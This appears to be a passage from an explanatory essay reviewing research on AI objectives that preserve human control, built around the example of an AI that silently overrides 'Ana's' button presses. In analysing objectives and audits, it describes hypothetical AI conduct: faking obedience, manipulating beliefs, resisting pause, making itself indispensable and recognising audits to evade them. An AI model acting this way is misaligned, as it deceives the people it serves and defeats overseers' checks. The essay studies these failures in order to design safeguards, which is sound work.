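In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) gave an assistant an objective of the same form as that of Ana's AI, which added the human's empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to the assistant's ordinary reward. They first tried it in a gridworld where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person and the assistant could move the blocks. With the person trapped in the centre, an assistant that inferred her goal from a list of two always got her there, in an average of 2.57 steps. When the true goal was missing from the list, it succeeded 55 per cent of the time. The empowering assistant had no information about her goal and always succeeded, but it took 4.8 steps.

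Du and colleagues then had 20 people try to land a simulated spacecraft with a copilot that could change their commands. People landed successfully 33 per cent of the time when the copilot had been trained with the empowerment term, and 17 per cent when it had been trained without it. They also agreed more strongly that they had enough control over the lander, by 4.7 to 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but this difference was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions.

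Computing empowerment would have been too slow, so the copilot instead received a bonus for how widely the lander's final position varied over ten random simulated flights. When the weight on this bonus was too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, which reduced the pilot's actual control. A hovering lander could still go almost anywhere, and the bonus did not reward going where the pilot was steering.

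*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) estimates empowerment from stored experience. The assistant learns representations of which future states tend to follow a situation, a human action and an assistant action. The method computes the assistant's reward by comparing the representation that includes the human's action with one that leaves it out, so the assistant gets more reward for futures that the human's action helps to predict.

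Both representations include the assistant's own action, which is a problem for someone like Ana, who affects the world only through the AI. If her press and the AI's response belonged to the same step, her press would add no information about the option once the AI's action was known, so the AI would earn nothing whether it obeyed or ignored her. If her press came one step earlier, obeying could earn credit. The stored experience also comes from people's usual behaviour, so the estimate could include the correlation that makes silent override look like partial obedience.

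Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that help with programming. They fine-tuned models on 4,138 examples drawn from programming-contest submissions and tested them with another language model playing the programmer. The empowering assistants beat all the alternatives on the share of problems solved at the first attempt. However, that success rate does not show who made the decisions in the programs.

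*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an AI that manages human power over the long term. Heitzig and Potham expect it to ask for confirmation before causing irreversible changes. They also warn that it might strategically manipulate people's beliefs, or sometimes refuse to be paused, if this increased total human power. Another risk is "wishful thinking", in which faulty training gives the AI a convenient but inaccurate model of the people it serves. Such an AI could overestimate Ana's power.

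These experiments give some evidence that assistants can learn to increase people's influence. They give much weaker evidence about illusions of control, because the assistant couldn't tell the human anything false about what it had done in the gridworlds and the landing game.

### Influence over things that matter, and over other people

Maximising capacity can lead an AI to offer people choices they have no use for. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has three steps and may hold any of four goals. One robot lets her flip seven switches unrelated to her goals, but blocks the goals. The other freezes the switches and lets her reach any goal. Her capacity is 9 bits with the first robot and about 3.7 bits with the second, so an AI that maximised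 capacity would act like the first. In Ana's case, this is the sham in which the AI obeys her on nine trivial decisions and overrides her on the important one.

Information measures also miss a rewired interface. If the AI always reversed Ana's presses, her influence would still be 1 bit, even though she would never get the option she pressed for.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, instead measure a person's power by how well she could attain each of many possible goals if she pursued it. The AI doesn't need to know which goal she has, but it needs a model of how she would behave with each one. If C is her chance of attaining a goal, discounted for delay, her power is

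power = log₂ (sum over possible goals of C²).

The exponent of 2 is the value they suggest, and it favours reliable control over a few goals above unreliable control over many.

If Ana's possible goals are "L happens" and "R happens", and delay doesn't matter, obeying gives her log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. Under silent override, if she always pursued one option, whether or not it was better, she would get it only half the time, so her power is log₂(0.25 + 0.25) = −1. If the button were reversed without her knowing, she would have no chance of attaining either goal, and the measure would fall without limit. Heitzig and Potham's full model keeps power from going below zero by requiring every state to satisfy at least one possible goal.

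The answer depends on the list of goals. If the only goal were "the better option happens", Ana would attain it every day under silent override and on 70 per cent of days if the AI obeyed, so overriding her would score higher. With all three goals on the list, obeying would score higher, by 1.3 bits to 0.6. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI that maximises this kind of measure can game the choice of goals. If the list is sound, the measure discourages silent override and trivial options, but it doesn't stop the AI from changing which goal Ana has.

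Giving one person more influence can take it from someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help a simulated user in small gridworlds shared with a bystander. They used 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability, and compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under an assistant that acted at random. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27 to 56 per cent of layouts, depending on their abilities. Assistants that inferred the user's goal reduced it in 49 to 96 per cent, with the highest figure coming from those that could freeze the bystander for three steps.

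An assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment was better for the bystander. Out of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached her own goals less often.

Simply adding up each person's control can still give the highest total when one person has all of it. Suppose Ana's brother has his own pair of buttons for the same two options. If the AI always obeys Ana, she has 1 bit and he has 0. If it tosses a coin each day to decide whom to obey, each has 0.19 bits, for a total of 0.38. Heitzig and Potham use an aggregate that gives more weight to people with less power, which would rank the coin toss higher.

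### Removing the reason to deceive

Another approach keeps the same measure of control but removes the AI's reason to create illusions of control. An AI with a felt-control term in its objective has an instrumental control incentive on Ana's belief. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) notes that analysing such incentives can help designers write safer objectives.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove such incentives by counting only the effects an action has along approved causal paths. The designer needs a causal model of the situation. Training simulates the AI's action along the approved paths, while everything else behaves as it would have after a fixed baseline action.

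When scoring policies in Ana's case, a designer could count what the AI does but replace its report to her with a baseline report. If the baseline report were always that the AI had carried out her press, the calculation would give her full felt control under any policy, so overriding her would score 1.5 and obeying her 1.2. If the baseline report were instead truthful about whether her press had decided the result, overriding her would score 1.0 and obeying her 1.2. The AI would then obey her, even though the designer had mistakenly rewarded felt control.

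With either baseline, the AI gains nothing from the report it actually sends, so this term gives it no reason to lie or to tell the truth.

The same method can remove the AI's reason to steer Ana. The designer would calculate the outcome from the button that she would have pressed without the AI's influence. But then the AI would gain nothing from giving honest advice either. If Ana usually took such advice, as in the earlier example, she would lose 0.24 a day without it. Sham options need a separate fix, because the choice of buttons can mislead her without any false report.

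Carey and Everitt consider a human who can ask an AI to shut down, and they state requirements directly on the AI's behaviour. They define an AI as obedient if it would certainly shut down when an intervention set the human's instruction to "shut down". A weaker definition requires only that the AI never in fact ignores such an instruction, which an AI could satisfy by making sure nobody ever gave one. The stronger definition rules out three arrangements of Ana's button: silent override, a standby override, and two buttons with the same effect.

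To limit steering, they also require the human to be vigilant, meaning she asks for shutdown whenever it is needed. This still leaves other kinds of manipulation. An AI could also make itself so indispensable that shutting it down would do serious harm, and then even a vigilant human would not need to ask for shutdown. Vigilance is also demanding. Ana misses the better option on three days in ten, so she would fail a similar standard for her own decisions.

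### Feedback after the consequences are known

Liang and colleagues made ratings less misleading by showing raters simulated consequences before they gave their ratings. They tested this hindsight method on three kinds of consulting task and report that what the system learned carried over between tasks. They caution that one simple simulation may not capture the results of longer, multi-stage processes.

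How well this would protect Ana depends on what the simulation showed her. Seeing only how her day went would not lower her rating of silent override. If she also saw which option the AI had carried out and judged each day separately, she would mark silent override down on only three days in ten, so it would still average higher than obeying (1.35 against 1.2). Only a simulation of what would have happened after the other press would lower its average rating to 1.0.

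Such a simulation would also reveal when two buttons do the same thing. It would reveal steering only if it also showed her how the AI had influenced her. The method takes time and computation, and someone other than the AI must be able to vouch for the simulation. Otherwise, the AI could gain by making the simulated consequences misleading, just as it gained by sending a misleading report.

### Random audits

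To check directly whether Ana's press affects the result, a device outside the AI's control could occasionally replace her press with a random one before the AI sees it, then record which option the AI carries out. Nobody seems to have tested such audits, but their strengths and drawbacks are easy to estimate.

An obedient AI would pass every audit. An AI that always overrode her would pass each audit with probability one half, because a random press picks the better option half the time. It would pass ten in a row about once in a thousand tries. An AI that overrode her on only one day in a hundred would fail one audit in 200 on average, so an auditor would need about 600 audits for a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

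An audit takes away Ana's control for the day and lowers her chance of a good outcome from 0.7 to 0.5, for a total loss of 0.7. With one audit every 50 days, the average loss is 0.014 a day. An AI with a felt-control term gains about 0.3 a day from silent override, so at that audit rate the penalty for a failed audit would have to exceed about 30 to remove its reason to override her.

For software, a less demanding audit may be possible. The auditor could run a copy of the AI on the same day's information, but with the other button pressed. If the copy and the original carried out the same option, Ana's choice did not determine the outcome. This audit would expose every override and require nothing from Ana.

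Both kinds of audit work only if the AI can't recognise them. The AI might recognise a random press because Ana would almost never make it, and a copy might be able to tell that it isn't acting in the real world. If training penalises failed audits, it also rewards the AI for spotting such signs. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a measure that uses interaction logs to compare how often people get what they pursue with how often they would get it by chance. They want developers to use it to monitor systems, not to train them, because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement. An auditor could likewise keep some audits out of training and use them only to check the result.

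A measure computed from logs cannot replace the audits. Under silent override, Ana gets the option she pressed on 70 per cent of days, compared with 50 per cent by chance, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' formula would again give 0.12 bits. The formula assumes that people's goals are independent of the facts the AI acts on, but Ana's presses are not independent of those facts.

Audits detect silent override and identical buttons. They detect trivial options only if auditors concentrate on important decisions. They can't detect steering, because an AI that steers Ana still carries out whatever she presses and so passes the audit. An auditor could withhold the AI's messages on random days to measure how much they change what she presses, but would still have to judge whether that influence was proper.

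### A benchmark for language models

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) measures how well AI assistants support human agency across six kinds of behaviour. Language models simulate users' questions and evaluate the answers, which makes it easier to test many systems. Support was generally low to moderate and varied between developers. Anthropic's models were the most supportive overall but did worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values. More capable models were not consistently more supportive.

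Reporting the behaviours separately is useful because a good average can hide a poor result on manipulation, the behaviour closest to steering. But the benchmark scores answers to a simulated user. Nobody makes a decision afterwards, so there is no outcome that could depend on one. An answer that leaves the choice to the user will often support her actual control, but it may only sound respectful, like the phrases in *Who's in Charge?* that swayed the automated grader.

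The benchmark therefore measures outward signs of support for control. A test of actual control would give an AI agent the same task twice, with opposite instructions on one important point, and compare what the agent did, ignoring what it said. This would catch overrides and sham options, but it would take more work because it would need realistic tasks with checkable results. It would miss steering, since the tester supplies the instructions. Evaluating the conversation that leads up to a decision is better suited to detecting steering.

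### Counting felt control only when it is accurate

People may want to feel in control as well as to be in control, and an objective that ignored the feeling would leave something out. A natural solution is to reward felt control only when it is accurate. The simplest version multiplies the two:

outcome + w × actual control × felt control.

At a weight of 0.5, obeying Ana scores 1.2 if she knows that her press works. Both kinds of override score 1.0, so the illusion of control adds nothing to the score.

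This version fails when Ana has control but doesn't know it. If b is her confidence that her press works, obeying her scores 0.7 + 0.5 × b, which is higher than overriding her only if b is above 0.6. If she were suspicious and only 10 per cent confident, obeying would score 0.75. An AI that could not convince her that her press works would then score higher by overriding her, so she would lose the control she had because she mistakenly believed she had none.

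Splitting the term avoids this. Suppose actual control adds 0.35 to the score and accurate felt control adds another 0.15. Obeying then scores at least 1.05 even if Ana is certain that the button is dead, and 1.2 if she knows that it works. The AI should obey her in both cases, and it also has a reason to tell her that the button works. Without a penalty for false felt control, silent and open override both score 1.0, so the AI has no reason to be honest about an override. Adding the penalty would make silent override score lower than open override.

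Control that people don't know about can be worth very little to them. If Ana thought the button didn't work and pressed at random, an obedient AI would give her a good day only half the time. Mistry and Liljeholm describe the classic experiments on learned helplessness, in which dogs that had received inescapable shocks later failed to escape shocks they could have avoided. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a person who can make a particular neuron fire. A neurosurgeon may notice this, but if the person never perceives the effect, she will never know that she controls it.

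This is a good reason to take perception into account. *Empowerment—an Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes empowerment as a measure of how much an agent influences its environment and how much of that influence it can perceive. Control that nobody could notice doesn't count, which resolves the neuron case, but an influence that exists only in the AI's reports still counts in full. To exclude that kind of influence, a designer could count only the information that travels from Ana's press to the option and from the option to her. Silent override would then score 0 because her press doesn't affect the option. Obeying her without letting her find out would also score 0, and obeying her with truthful reports would score 1 bit. This measure could supply the bonus for accurate felt control, alongside a separate reward for actual control.

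The combined objective takes more work to apply than a term for actual control alone, because the AI also has to estimate what Ana believes. Rewarding the belief gives the AI a reason to convince her by whatever means work best, even when the belief is true. The objective also doesn't prevent steering, because Ana is still right that her press decides what happens when the AI has steered her. If the AI could falsify the measure of actual control as well as its reports to her, silent override would again receive the full autonomy term and score 1.5.
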